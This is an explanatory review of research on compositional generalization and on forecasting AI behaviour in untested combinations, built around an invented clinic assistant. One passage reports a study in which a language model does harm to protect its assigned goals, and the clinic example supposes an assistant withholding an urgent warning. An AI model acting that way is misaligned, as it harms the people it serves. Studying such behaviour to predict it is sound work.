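# Compositional generalization research as evidence for predicting out-of-distribution AI behavior

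## The question and the terms it needs

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts correctly. Human language depends on it. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) give the example of an invented verb, "to dax". Anyone who learns what it means can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice" without having encountered the two words together. Whether neural networks (the trained programs behind today's chatbots and translation tools) can do the same has been disputed since the late 1980s, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and others argued that they could not. Over the past decade, machine-learning researchers have built many tests for this ability.

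Those tests bear on a practical problem. A developer tries out an AI system in some combinations of circumstances, finds the results acceptable and releases it. Users then bring combinations that nobody tried, because the possible combinations multiply much faster than anyone can test them, and the developer needs to predict how the system will behave in them. The natural inference, that a system that behaved well when it met A and when it met B will behave well when it meets both, is sometimes sound, but it is hard to know when.

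### An invented example: the clinic's assistant

Suppose a medical clinic offers an AI assistant by web chat, text message and telephone, in English, Spanish, Arabic and Vietnamese. The developer has trained the assistant on three rules: keep patient data private, warn of danger, and follow the clinic's instructions. Any combination of these rules may apply in a given conversation, including none, which makes eight combinations. Across four languages and three channels, that makes 96 kinds of conversation, and a real clinic would have many more.

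Suppose the developer tests ordinary requests and each rule by itself in every language and channel, but tests pairs of rules only in English on the web chat. The assistant passes every test. Then a woman texts in Vietnamese that her brother, a patient, has taken a double dose of his blood thinner and has a terrible headache. She asks whether he takes anything else that could make it worse. His record lists a drug that could. The clinic has instructed the assistant never to discuss medication by text and to send such questions to the phone line, which opens at 8 a.m.

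All three rules apply. The developer meant them to work together, so that the assistant tells her to call an ambulance now and discloses nothing from the record. But the assistant might instead tell her when the phone line opens, or name the drug. Nobody has tried this case or any other in which all three rules apply.

### Components, coverage and dispositions

A *component* is a single skill, rule, value or feature of a situation that someone can train or measure alone. The clinic's rules, Vietnamese and text messaging are all components. A *combination* is two or more components present at once or applied in sequence. *Compositional generalization* is correct behavior on combinations absent from training, given training on their components in other combinations. The definition requires training on the components because a model can also fail when it lacks one of them. If the assistant had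 never trained on Tagalog, its failure in Tagalog would not be evidence about its ability to combine components.

*Out-of-distribution* is a wider term that describes cases drawn from a different range or mixture of situations than the training or test data. The Tagalog message is out-of-distribution, and so is the Vietnamese one about the blood thinner. A new combination isn't always out-of-distribution. If the developer sets aside a random fifth of a large collection of conversations, many of those will contain combinations that occur nowhere else in the collection, yet they come from the same mixture as the rest. High scores on such a random sample are common, but they are weak evidence of how a model will handle the sister's text.

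*Coverage* is the share of possible combinations, or of a stated kind of combination, that appears in a training or test set. A coverage figure is meaningful only if the reader knows what it is a share of. The clinic's developer has tested 51 of the 96 kinds of conversation, but only three of the 36 with exactly two rules at stake and none of the twelve with all three.

A model's *capability* is what it can do, and its *disposition* is what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. The assistant may always answer correctly when asked directly, in Vietnamese, whether a bad headache after a double dose of blood thinner is an emergency, but it may not volunteer that warning when an instruction from the clinic points the other way. The clinic is mostly concerned with disposition, but most of the older research on compositional generalization measures capability, since it tests whether a network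 produces the one right answer to each item.

### How a forecast from components can fail

There are three ways for the developer's inference to go wrong, and they call for different remedies.

The assistant may never have learned the components separately. If nearly all its training examples of danger came from English phone calls, it could have learned only to react to certain English phrases. The developer would then list "warn of danger" and "English" as two components, but the model would have learned them as one. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, mentions a similar case from image recognition, in which models have trouble identifying a horse standing on anything other than grass because so many of the horses in their training pictures stood in pastures. Fixing this requires examples that show the component in more varied contexts, rather than more examples of the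 same kind.

Even well-separated components may interact, meaning that their combination has an effect that their separate effects do not account for. The assistant might reliably warn people of danger and reliably keep records confidential, yet fail to warn when the evidence of danger is in someone's record. An additive model, which predicts behavior by summing one contribution per component, cannot capture such an effect. Only a test of the combination would reveal it.

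Or the training data may have left the intended rule open. Perhaps every warning in the training examples went to the patient in person, because whoever wrote them pictured it that way. Those examples fit "warn anyone who can act on it" and "warn the patient" equally well, but the two rules give different answers for the sister's text. Conklin, who traces the point to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, says that data always underspecify the generalizations that produced them. This is usually called underdetermination. In this case, the assistant may have learned a rule perfectly and apply it in every combination, but it is the wrong rule. An example for which the candidate rules give different answers would settle the question.

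The developer could not tell from a single bad answer to the sister which of these had happened. Finding out takes experiments, most of which depend on how one divides the data.

### Familiar parts, new combination

The standard method is to split a set of cases so that the training set contains every component and the test set contains only new combinations of them. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) define this formally in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*. Each input is a list of component values, x = (c₁, …, c_K), and the correct output has the form f(x) = g(φ₁(c₁), …, φ_K(c_K)), where the φ functions convert each component separately and g combines the results. The researcher divides all possible inputs into training and test sets that don't overlap, with every value of every component appearing somewhere in training. Fu and Liu (2026), in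 *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, add that the rules for combining components must also appear in training. If a network fails on such a test set, unfamiliar components can't be the reason.

The condition is easy to meet, though, so it guarantees less than it seems to. Four conversations would satisfy it for the whole clinic: an English web chat with privacy at stake, a Spanish text about a danger, an Arabic phone call that depends on an instruction, and a Vietnamese web chat about opening hours. These include every language, channel and rule, but few people would trust an assistant on the basis of about 4% coverage.

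A second weakness appeared with large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous collections of it before anyone adapts them to a task. The split assumes that the researcher knows what the model has seen, but the model may have seen the supposedly new combinations during that earlier training. Xu and colleagues call this problem combination leakage. A good score could then reflect memory, which doesn't help predict how the model will handle a combination that really is new.

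The same split can be applied to the forecaster instead of the model. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) presented one language model with conflicts in which it could preserve a goal only by doing harm. They measured how the model ranked the goals against one another and the harms against one another, fitted a formula for combining the two scores on some goal–harm pairs, and used it to predict the model's choices on held-out pairs. The formula explained over half of the variation in those choices. The split determined only which pairs the formula was fitted on, regardless of what the model had been trained on. This is arguably the closer match for the clinic, since the developer wants to forecast the assistant's choices and cares little about whether it recombines anything.

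### SCAN and what became of it

The best-known test of the older kind is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni built as a miniature language of 20,910 navigation commands, each with one correct sequence of actions ("jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP). They trained recurrent networks, the usual design for language at the time, on some commands and tested them on others. When the test commands were picked at random, the best network got 99.8% right. Another training set included every command for the other verbs but only the bare command "jump", and the best network then scored 1.2% on commands such as "jump twice". When they withheld combinations of "turn left" in the same way, the best score was 90.3%. This is probably because the left-turn action also appeared in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks saw it combined with other actions, while the jump action occurred nowhere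 else. One network that had mostly mastered "turn left" could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but still failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left".

That last detail should worry a forecaster more than the low scores do, because no tester would think to check the shorter command after seeing the longer one succeed. SCAN also illustrates coverage. When Lake and Baroni trained on a random 1%, 2% and 4% of the commands, accuracy on the rest was about 5%, 54% and 93%. These results show less generalization than the small samples suggest, because even the 2% sample contained every simple command in the test set. The test commands were new mainly in how "and" or "after" joined the simple ones.

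The benchmark has since lost much of its authority, partly because some of its splits withheld more from training than their labels suggested. Lake and Baroni's length split trained networks on short action sequences and tested them on long ones. The best result was 20.8%, and many readers took this as a finding about length. But *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that the training set also lacked one whole command pattern (commands like "walk around left thrice"), which appeared in about 80% of the test commands.

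Researchers also found ways to get nearly everything right on SCAN. According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), many of these either add training data or drastically change the network's design, in ways that nobody has shown to work beyond such benchmarks. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did no training. They gave a version of the language model GPT-3 a few worked examples that break a command into smaller commands and solve those in order, and it scored 99.7% on the length split. With examples that showed only commands and answers, the same model scored 16.7%. In 2026, Fu and Liu used several methods to train two open models of seven and eight billion parameters further on SCAN, and the models scored between 12% and 23% on that split. Success on SCAN therefore depends on the model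 and a great deal on the procedure, so a developer who measures a capability under one procedure should be slow to assume it under another.

The most useful later result suggests why the original networks failed on "jump". In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) kept the size of the training set roughly constant and added made-up verbs that behave like the real ones. With none added, their small networks got between 0% and 3% of the held-out "jump" commands right. With ninety, accuracy rose as high as 93%. They saw the same pattern in COGS, a benchmark for producing the logical form of English sentences. Adding new kinds of noun phrase raised accuracy on one notoriously hard test from about 2% to 92%, while adding more sentences of the old kinds did nothing. On this reading, the original networks had seen too few verbs to learn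 "verb" as a class, which is a very pure case of the separability failure. Moisio and colleagues warn that conclusions from such simplified data may not carry over to models trained on real language, and their SCAN networks had only about a million parameters. If the result does carry over, the variety of warnings the assistant saw in training should matter more to the clinic's developer than the total number.

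Distance from the training data is evidence about how difficult an untried situation will be only if one also knows what produced the distance. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) introduced a score called compound divergence, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the mix of combinations in the test set departs from the mix in training. Accuracy fell steeply as the score rose. But Moisio and colleagues found that adding verbs to the training set raised both the divergence and the accuracy, because the training data grew richer while the test stayed the same.

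### Where the evidence comes from

Research that bears on the clinic's question now goes well beyond miniature languages. Some studies use mathematics, or networks small enough that the researcher knows exactly what they were trained on, to find when behavior on trained combinations determines behavior on untrained ones. Others test whether a large language model's success on two skills predicts its success on a task that needs both. A newer group studies dispositions. Some of these experiments train a model on data that fits two rules and observe which one it follows. Others test values and refusals in unfamiliar settings, examine what happens when trained rules conflict, or, like Jaipersaud and Creager's, try to predict choices from separately measured preferences. Researchers have also merged the weights of several models and checked whether the safety training of each survives. Records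 of deployed systems add evidence from combinations that no one designed. Experimental control is tightest in studies of grammar or arithmetic and loosest in the cases most like the clinic's, such as a worried sister texting at night.

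## Theory and small-network experiments: when trained combinations settle untrained ones

### Three cells and the fourth

A two-by-two grid gives a very small version of the clinic's problem. Its rows, A and B, are two values of one component, and its columns, x and y, are two values of another. Each cell holds the score for one combination, and three of the four have been measured: (A,x) = 1, (A,y) = 3 and (B,x) = 2. If every score is the sum of one number for its row and one for its column, these three scores determine the fourth. Moving from x to y adds 2 in row A, so it also adds 2 in row B, and (B,y) must be 4.

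That inference depends on the additive model. If the row and column numbers multiply instead, the same three measurements give 6 for the unmeasured cell. The size of the interaction is (B,y) − (B,x) − (A,y) + (A,x), which is zero exactly when the scores add. This expression includes the unmeasured cell, so we can't tell from the other three whether the interaction is zero.

Yes-or-no behavior shows this more plainly. Let B and y mean that some feature is present, and A and x that it is absent. The rules below agree on all three measured cells and disagree on the last:

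| Rule | (A,x) | (A,y) | (B,x) | (B,y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Exclusive-or gives 1 when exactly one of the two features is present. An assistant follows this rule if it leaves its script when either a danger or a privacy question comes up alone, but sticks to the script when both come up. A tester who tried only the single cases would see nothing wrong.

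Where the additive model holds, it needs few measurements. It has nine unknown numbers for the clinic's 96 kinds of conversation, so testing nine conversations is enough to forecast the rest. These are an ordinary web chat in English and eight others that each change one thing about it (three other languages, two other channels, three rules). The developer has tested all nine and 42 more, which can serve as checks on the additive forecast. These checks would quickly reveal an interaction between Vietnamese and texting. But only three of the 42 involve two rules, all in English on the web chat, so they provide very little evidence about interactions between rules.

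The developer's results are also hard to use because the assistant passed every test. When all the scores are the same, the additive model forecasts that score everywhere. A graded measure, such as how often the assistant gives the warning in a hundred tries, would be more informative. Even then, the choice of scale matters. A frequency can't go above 100%, so two effects that each raise it from 50% to 90% can't simply add.

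### What a kernel model does with a new combination

Whether a trained network handles new combinations by adding contributions from their parts depends on how it learns. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) analyzes this for kernel models, which compute the response to a new input from its similarity to each training input. The response is f(x) = Σ aᵢK(x, xᵢ), where K measures similarity and training sets the weights aᵢ. The model's internal features stay fixed, and training changes only how the model combines them. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like this, as do some networks during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples).

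Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square. They regard this as the best case for compositional generalization. Their main theorem is that the response to any input is then a sum with one term for each component and each conjunction (combination of components) that the input shares with some training example. They call this conjunction-wise additivity.

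With two components, the response to a trained pair is f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are the component values. The last term is specific to the pair and lets the model fit any training data, including exclusive-or. A new pair has no such term because the model never trained on it, so the response is just f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂). A kernel model trained on three cells of the exclusive-or grid will therefore add the component terms for the fourth and get it wrong. This still helps a developer forecast behavior, because an additive model can predict what a learner of this kind will do even on tasks where addition gives the wrong answer.

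The theorem also implies that a kernel model can learn from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" that A is bigger than C, but can't learn from "A matches B" and "B matches C" that A matches C. It can solve the first task by giving each item a rank and comparing ranks. Whether two items match depends on the pair, much as in exclusive-or, so it can't be computed by adding one value for each item.

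With three or more components, a model can generalize further because it can reuse what it learned about combinations of some of them. Suppose the assistant were a kernel model trained on the same kinds of conversation that the developer tested. It would respond to the sister's text by adding up values for Vietnamese, for texting, for each rule, for each rule in a Vietnamese text, and for each pair of rules as learned from the English web chats. It would have no value for all three rules together, or for two rules together in Vietnamese. If the right answer depends on either, the model will get it wrong.

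Even on tasks that a kernel model can solve in principle, Lippl and Stachenfeld found that it may fail. They call one failure the memorization leak. In their example, each of two components has a hidden value from −4 to 4, the model has to output the sum, and the training set contains every pair in which at least one value is zero. The model fits the training pairs perfectly, but it spreads the credit over the two components and the memorized pair, because gradient descent (the usual training procedure, which reduces error in small steps) settles on the smallest weights that fit the data. On a new pair the memorized share is missing and the answer comes out too small. It equals the true sum multiplied by

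m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where S is the share of the representation devoted to each single component (0.5 if it encodes no pairs at all) and p is the number of values that appear in training with every possible partner. In the example p is 1. With S = 0.4, m is two-thirds, so the model answers 4 when asked for 3 + 3. Raising p to 3 brings m up to about 0.86. The same kind of model, with S = 0.4 and no constant term, gives about 2.5 for the missing cell of the opening grid instead of 4.

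The other failure, shortcut bias, is worse. Here a context component determines which of two features decides the answer, and each feature points to category 1 or category 2. The hardest version of the task omits from training every case in which the first feature points to 2 and the second to 1. In the remaining cases, the context alone predicts the answer two times out of three, because the answer is mostly category 1 when the first feature counts and mostly category 2 when the second does. A model that relies on this shortcut and memorizes the exceptions fits its training data but gets every omitted case wrong. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that each kernel model scored either 100% or 0% on the new combinations, depending on details such as the depth of the network that produced its features.

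Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained ordinary image networks of three designs on versions of both tasks made from pictures of digits and objects. A conjunction-wise additive formula predicted the networks' responses very well. On the addition task, the outputs were compressed, as the formula for m implies. The compression was stronger when the two digits were close together, which makes the network encode them more as a pair. On the hardest context task, the networks did worse than chance. The agreement with the theory is mostly qualitative, because Lippl and Stachenfeld derive no numerical bounds for deep networks. They did not test large language models, and they note that networks that learn in other ways may not have these limits.

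### More tasks and bigger networks

Ordinary networks change their internal features as they train, and this can help them generalize considerably further. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, built a family of artificial tasks to find out how much further. Each task adds together up to K of M modules, which are tables of weights, at varying strengths to make a small network. The correct output is that network's output. With 16 modules and up to three at a time, there are 696 possible selections, even before the strengths vary. The small network applies a non-linear step after adding the modules, so its output for two modules is generally not the sum of its outputs for each. The modules therefore interact, but in the same way in every task.

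Redhardt and colleagues trained plain feedforward networks on some tasks and tested them on the rest, holding out between an eighth and more than 99% of the tasks. As the number of possible tasks grew, the number of training tasks a network needed grew much more slowly. Given enough data, larger networks also did better, even though they have more room to memorize their training tasks. Redhardt and colleagues prove a theorem about network size that may partly explain this. Memorizing every task takes a number of neurons that grows exponentially, while a network that has captured the modules and the way they combine needs only on the order of 1/√ε + M neurons to keep its error within ε. The theorem shows that such a network exists, but Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge that whether training will find it is an open question.

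All of this depends on which tasks the training set contains. Every module has to appear in it, as the standard split also requires. The modules also have to be connected, meaning that no group of them appears only among themselves. The clinic's four conversations cover every language, channel and rule, but they are not connected. The Spanish text about a danger shares no language, channel or rule with the other three, so nothing in the set separates the contribution of Spanish from that of texting. Redhardt and colleagues prove that when the training tasks are disconnected, different task families can produce exactly the same training data. In their experiments, breaking either condition hurt generalization. A few very common modules did no harm, but a few rare ones caused a noticeable drop. How often the clinic's rarest component appears in training may therefore matter more than average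 coverage.

They also tested whether a linear decoder, which computes a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, could recover which modules a task used. For networks that generalized, it succeeded almost completely on held-out tasks, even when the network had received only a few worked examples of the task and no list of modules. Across networks of different sizes and training sets, the decoder's performance correlated very closely with how well the network generalized. Networks that received the list of modules directly but failed to generalize lost that information in their deeper layers. Other researchers have proposed related internal measures, such as homomorphism error, the gap between a model's representation of a whole and the representation predicted from its parts.

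The relation between decodability and success was weaker in real systems. Redhardt and colleagues asked four image generators for scenes such as a panda with melons for eyes and a Hawaiian shirt, and measured how often each kind of prompt succeeded and how well a decoder could recover its components. Decodability accounted for between 49% and 76% of the variation in success, depending on the generator.

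This result does not generally justify finding components inside a model and then trusting their combinations. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports consistent evidence that networks encode information compositionally, but also a long record of similar networks failing on new combinations. Networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made errors when it appeared as the object. The paper suggests one possible explanation, that a network may form compositional representations only for combinations it has already encountered. If so, a decoder that works on trained combinations is weak evidence about untrained ones. In the experiments on artificial tasks, Redhardt and colleagues' decoder passed a harder test because it also worked on tasks that the network had never trained on.

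### Which pairs the network sees

Redhardt and colleagues knew every module because they had made them. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) controlled the combinations in the same way but used images. Each picture shows one object, and the network has to name two concepts, such as its color and its shape. Each concept has n possible values, giving an n-by-n grid of combinations, and every value appears in training with exactly k partners. Position, rotation and other features vary freely, so the network sees many different pictures of each trained combination. To give the networks the best possible chance, the researchers chose the version of each network that scored highest on the test combinations.

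When each concept had three values and each value was trained with two partners, the networks were close to perfect on the trained pairs, but their accuracy on new pairs fell by 27% to 95%. In every set of images, accuracy on at least one concept fell by only 3% to 17%, while accuracy on the other collapsed. A single average over concepts would have hidden this difference. It would also hide the failure of an assistant that still answers in Vietnamese but stops giving warnings.

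More pictures of the same pairs hardly helped. When Uselis and colleagues increased the training set fourfold, accuracy on new pairs still fell by 60% to 80%. But this was about the hardest possible test of whether more data helps, so it doesn't show that quantity is useless in general. Each value appeared with only one partner, so every red object might be a square and every square red, and no number of red squares can teach a network which of the two features is the color. Redhardt and colleagues got their gains from data by adding new combinations, which is consistent with this result.

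In the image experiments, training on more values for each concept, or more partners for each value, did help. When the networks trained on less than about 10% of the pairs, they couldn't reliably tell the concepts apart. Between a quarter and three-quarters, a decoder could recover both concepts perfectly, but accuracy on new pairs stayed at 60% to 80%. Above three-quarters, that accuracy passed 90% on most of the image sets, and the internal representation had become close to additive. The network's activity for a red square was nearly the sum of a vector (a list of numbers) for red and a vector for square, and the directions for color and shape were nearly perpendicular.

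Uselis and colleagues also prove that if such a representation is exactly additive and the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent of one another, two partners per value are enough to train a linear classifier that gets every remaining pair right. This is the inference from the two-by-two grid applied to vectors. With ten colors and ten shapes, training on 20 pairs would be enough to classify the other 80. However, networks in the experiments acquired the additive representation only after training on most of the grid. The proof covers only the data needed to train the classifier once the network has that representation.

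Uselis and colleagues looked for a representation already in place in CLIP and DINO, large models pretrained on huge image collections. They paired each concept value with two values of another concept. The best model scored above 90% on new pairs for some concepts, such as color or background, but no model reached the perfect scores that exact additivity would give.

A year later the same team asked whether a model needs this structure. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) consider concepts with two values each and a linear classifier trained on top of a fixed representation. They require the classifier to be right on every combination, and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted subset of combinations it trained on. One permitted kind of subset is a starting combination plus one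 variation per concept, which is how the nine clinic conversations are laid out. They prove that to meet these requirements the representation must be additive, with perpendicular directions for different concepts, and that such a representation is sufficient.

The requirement of identical probabilities is strong, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealization, so a model could presumably generalize quite well without meeting it. They found that an additive formula explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the representations of existing image models, against 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Models with more additive representations were also more accurate on new combinations. Additivity is therefore useful to measure when comparing image models, but with about half the variation unexplained, it doesn't justify skipping the test of a particular combination.

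### When a new combination isn't new

The share of combinations in training doesn't by itself determine whether a network gets the rest right. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that trained on 80% of the combinations and got none of the others right. The networks are small transformers, the design behind today's language models, and their tasks are short sequences of operations on a string of letters. In the cleanest version, each of six operations is a random table that replaces every letter with another. Networks trained to write only the final answer scored exactly 0% on new sequences, even sequences of two operations. Networks trained to write out each intermediate result were nearly perfect on new sequences of the length they had trained on.

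Pruthi and colleagues then gave the answer-only networks an extra operation that does nothing, and the networks' scores on new sequences rose to nearly 100%. This happened because "do nothing, shift, sort" and "shift, do nothing, sort" are different sequences with the same overall effect, which the researchers call composition equivalence. A network that has learned one can answer the other without composing anything. Ordinary operations produce such equivalences too, since sorting a string's most common letter gives the same result as finding the most common letter of the sorted string.

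To measure how much of the apparent generalization came from this, they grouped sequences by their overall effect and varied how many test sequences had an equivalent in training. Accuracy rose from close to zero when none did to roughly 70% to 80% when all did. They counted two sequences as equivalent if they agreed on as little as 1% of inputs. When they required agreement on at least 95% of inputs instead, the networks scored 84% on test sequences classed as having no equivalent in training. A tester using that stricter definition would have missed many equivalents and concluded that the networks generalize well.

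Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *The Coverage Principle*, that models relying mainly on pattern matching can't reliably go beyond swapping one fragment for another that gives the same result in the same contexts. This affects how to count the clinic's untested conversations. Many of the 45 require something the assistant has already done, such as telling a caller to ring for an ambulance. The sister's text requires a warning based on a record that the assistant must not reveal, at an hour when the clinic has told it to send her elsewhere. No single-rule test requires a response like that.

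Networks that wrote out intermediate steps still did worse on some test sequences. Pruthi and colleagues also varied what they call module coverage, which is how closely the positions and neighbors of each operation in the test sequences match those in training. They measured the mismatch on a continuous scale, rather than only checking whether an operation ever appears in a given position. As the mismatch grew, accuracy fell steadily for both kinds of network. The step-by-step networks also lost their near-perfect scores on sequences much longer or shorter than those in training. Accuracy fell further on a test set with both problems, because equivalent sequences had encouraged the networks to learn shortcuts.

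Pruthi and colleagues repeated the equivalence experiment on the language model Llama 3-8B, which they fine-tuned to predict the output of short programs. Accuracy on a function improved substantially when the training set contained other programs for the same function, and only slightly when it didn't. This suggests that equivalence helps, but real programs differ in length, order and structure at once, and the researchers don't claim that equivalence is the whole explanation.

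### Certificates computed from the parts

*When Does Composition Compose?* (Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and Shastry, 2026) claims to provide a guarantee, a "certifiable safety radius", that a developer could compute from data about the components alone, before testing the model on any new combination. The guarantee is based on compositional faithfulness, which measures how accurately the model's internal way of combining parts mirrors the true compositional structure of the task. The paper reports support from SCAN, COGS, two question-answering benchmarks and an audit of two open language models.

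The exclusive-or table shows why such a guarantee needs something besides component data. The sum, or and exclusive-or rules agree on all the single-component cells, so a radius computed from those cells would be the same for all three, but the model's one answer for the last cell can match at most one of them. The missing information has to come from an assumption, here that the task has a definite structure which the model's internal operation matches to a known accuracy. This is reasonable on SCAN, because Lake and Baroni wrote the grammar. The clinic's developer can also write down how the three rules ought to combine, but doesn't know whether the assistant combines them that way. Without a trustworthy reading of its internals, the developer can find out only by watching it combine them. The benchmarks named as support are also tasks with right answers, so "safety" here means freedom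 from error on new combinations, which is much less than good judgment when rules conflict.

In *The Spurious Composition Problem*, an overlapping group (Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues) proposes a more modest measurement of how much a model's representation of one component leaks information about the components it usually appears with. A representation of "horse" that carries traces of grass would score badly. They propose that the absence of such leakage is necessary and sufficient for systematic generalization. Leakage seems useful as a sign that the model never learned the components separately. But whether its absence is sufficient must again depend on an assumption about how parts combine, because a model can represent the rows and columns of the exclusive-or grid without leakage and still have no basis for filling in the last cell.

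A certificate can work when someone supplies the combining rule from outside. *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) studies image classifiers that identify parts, such as a bird's beak and tail, and look up the class in a table written by people. For a class the system has never seen, the table alone defines the right answer. The safety margin is the number of parts that separate one class from the nearest alternative. On pictures of artificial birds, none of the 1,195 certificates with a margin of two or more was wrong. On traffic signs, all 29 certificates for unseen signs with a margin of two were wrong. In 16 of these, the same component misread both the pictogram and the text. A margin of two protects against one misread part, but here two were misread. The clinic's assistant could fail in the same way. If it misunderstands a Vietnamese description of a symptom, it may misapply both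 the warning rule and the clinic's instruction.

*agent-risk* (2026), on how to assess the risk of changes to AI agents, gives three conditions under which separate tests of a component reveal its behavior in a combined system. The tester must know how often the combined system will meet each situation, the component must behave the same way in a given situation whether it runs alone or with others, and the separate tests must have included every situation that the combined system meets. If 10% of the combined system's situations never came up in the separate tests, and the tester assumes nothing further about the component, then its chance of a given failure is known only to within a range 10 percentage points wide, however many tests the developer ran on the other 90%. Combining the components' failure rates into one rate for a multi-step task takes a further assumption about whether they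 fail together.

Of these conditions, the one about unchanged behavior is the most doubtful for the clinic. The assistant's three rules are tendencies of one network, not separate programs, so there is no particular reason to expect that its tendency to warn will stay the same when an instruction conflicts with it.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) has a sensible format for stating all this. It defines a certificate as a bound, the assumptions behind it and its scope, which includes the mix of tasks, the model versions and how the models connect. The certificate does not apply outside that scope, so it lapses when the developer upgrades a model.

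### What carries over to a large model

Some of these results hold for a model of any size. Three cells can't determine the fourth without an assumption about how components combine, and a training set whose parts never mix can't separate their effects. Because these limits come from the data, a larger network can overcome them only with knowledge from elsewhere. Large language models have a lot of such knowledge from their earlier training, and some of it may help with the sister's text, but that knowledge also makes combination leakage possible.

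The encouraging results are harder to transfer to a large model because they depend on conditions that nobody can check there. Even the model's components are uncertain. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which studies reasoning in language models, treats the underlying modules as unobserved and concludes that generalization depends on whether training recovers something equivalent to them. A developer who lists "privacy", "danger" and "instructions" as a model's components is therefore guessing how the network is divided.

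Coverage is no easier to establish. Uselis and colleagues found that in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, most pairings of common nouns and adjectives are rare or absent, including ordinary ones such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple". They could count those pairings because the data is public, but outsiders can't inspect the training data of most commercial language models at all. Redhardt and colleagues say that finding training distributions that support compositional generalization remains an open problem for real-world data generally. The developer does know the examples used to train the clinic's three rules, and could check that each rule appears in every language and channel and that the pairs are connected. Passing those checks would rule out some failures, but it wouldn't establish that the rules combine correctly.

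For the same reason, the numbers in these studies don't transfer from one system to another. An exactly additive representation generalizes to untrained combinations if each value appears in training with two partners. Certain image networks generalized after training on three-quarters of a grid of combinations, but training on four-fifths produced no generalization in small transformers that had to chain two lookup tables in one step. No one has measured which of these systems the clinic's assistant resembles.

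Better measurement of components and coverage would not reveal the assistant's dispositions. All of these experiments test capability, because researchers scored each network against one correct output. The assistant's reply to the sister may depend instead on which rule it puts first when it knows what each requires.

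## Calculating success on a combined task from success on its parts

Developers often have a success rate for each part of a task and need one for the whole, which they usually estimate by multiplying the rates for the parts. If a task has N steps and the system gets step i right with probability pᵢ, this product rule gives the probability of getting every step right as p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N, or pᴺ if every step has the same success probability p. Engineers have long used this rule for machines that stop when any part fails. By this rule, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time has a chance of about 0.90 of completing ten steps without an error, and about 0.37 of completing a hundred.

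Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of steps a system can complete at a given overall success rate s. This number is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the success rate per step. At 99% per step, a system completes a 69-step task about half the time. At 99.9%, it completes a 693-step task about half the time. Two systems with almost the same score on single steps can therefore differ tenfold in the length of task they can complete.

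The rule assumes that errors on different steps are independent, that each component works as well in combination as it does alone, and that the system never recovers from an error. Any of these assumptions can be false, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

### The limits without independence

Suppose the clinic's assistant faces 100 conversations in which both the privacy rule and the danger rule apply. It keeps the record private in 90 of them and gives the warning in 90. If the ten disclosures and the ten missed warnings fall in the same conversations, the assistant handles 90 correctly. If they all fall in different conversations, it handles 80 correctly. In general, when two components succeed with probabilities p and q, the chance that both succeed lies between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). If the two successes are independent, the chance is the product pq, which is 0.81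 in this example.

The same reasoning applies to tasks with more steps. The lowest possible success rate on the combined task is one minus the sum of the steps' error rates, or zero if that is negative, and the highest is the success rate of the weakest step.

| Success per step | Steps | Lowest possible | Product | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.904 | 0.99 |
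| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.99 |

When a task has few steps and errors are rare, the product of the steps' success rates is close to the lowest possible success rate for the whole task, so dependence between errors can't lower success much below that product. Over a hundred steps, the lowest and highest possible rates are so far apart that they are nearly useless without some knowledge of how the errors cluster.

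These limits don't assume independence, but calculating them still requires success rates from conversations in which both rules apply. The clinic's developer mostly has rates from conversations in which only one applies.

### Do parts work as well together as alone?

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether success rates on the parts stay the same in a combined task and whether successes on the parts are independent. They gave language models writing tasks with one to ten compatible instructions about form, such as including a keyword or keeping to a length, and used a program to check each instruction. They then predicted how often a model would follow every instruction by multiplying its success rates on each one. With rates from single-instruction prompts, the predictions missed by an average of 21 percentage points for five instructions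 and 34 for ten. With rates from prompts that also contained the other instructions, they missed by only 4 points for five instructions and 2 for ten.

So independence was a good approximation here, and nearly all of the error came from assuming that an instruction is as easy to follow alongside others as on its own. In an extreme case from a companion test on writing code, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept its lines under a maximum length 99% of the time when that was the only style instruction, but 20% of the time when there were five others.

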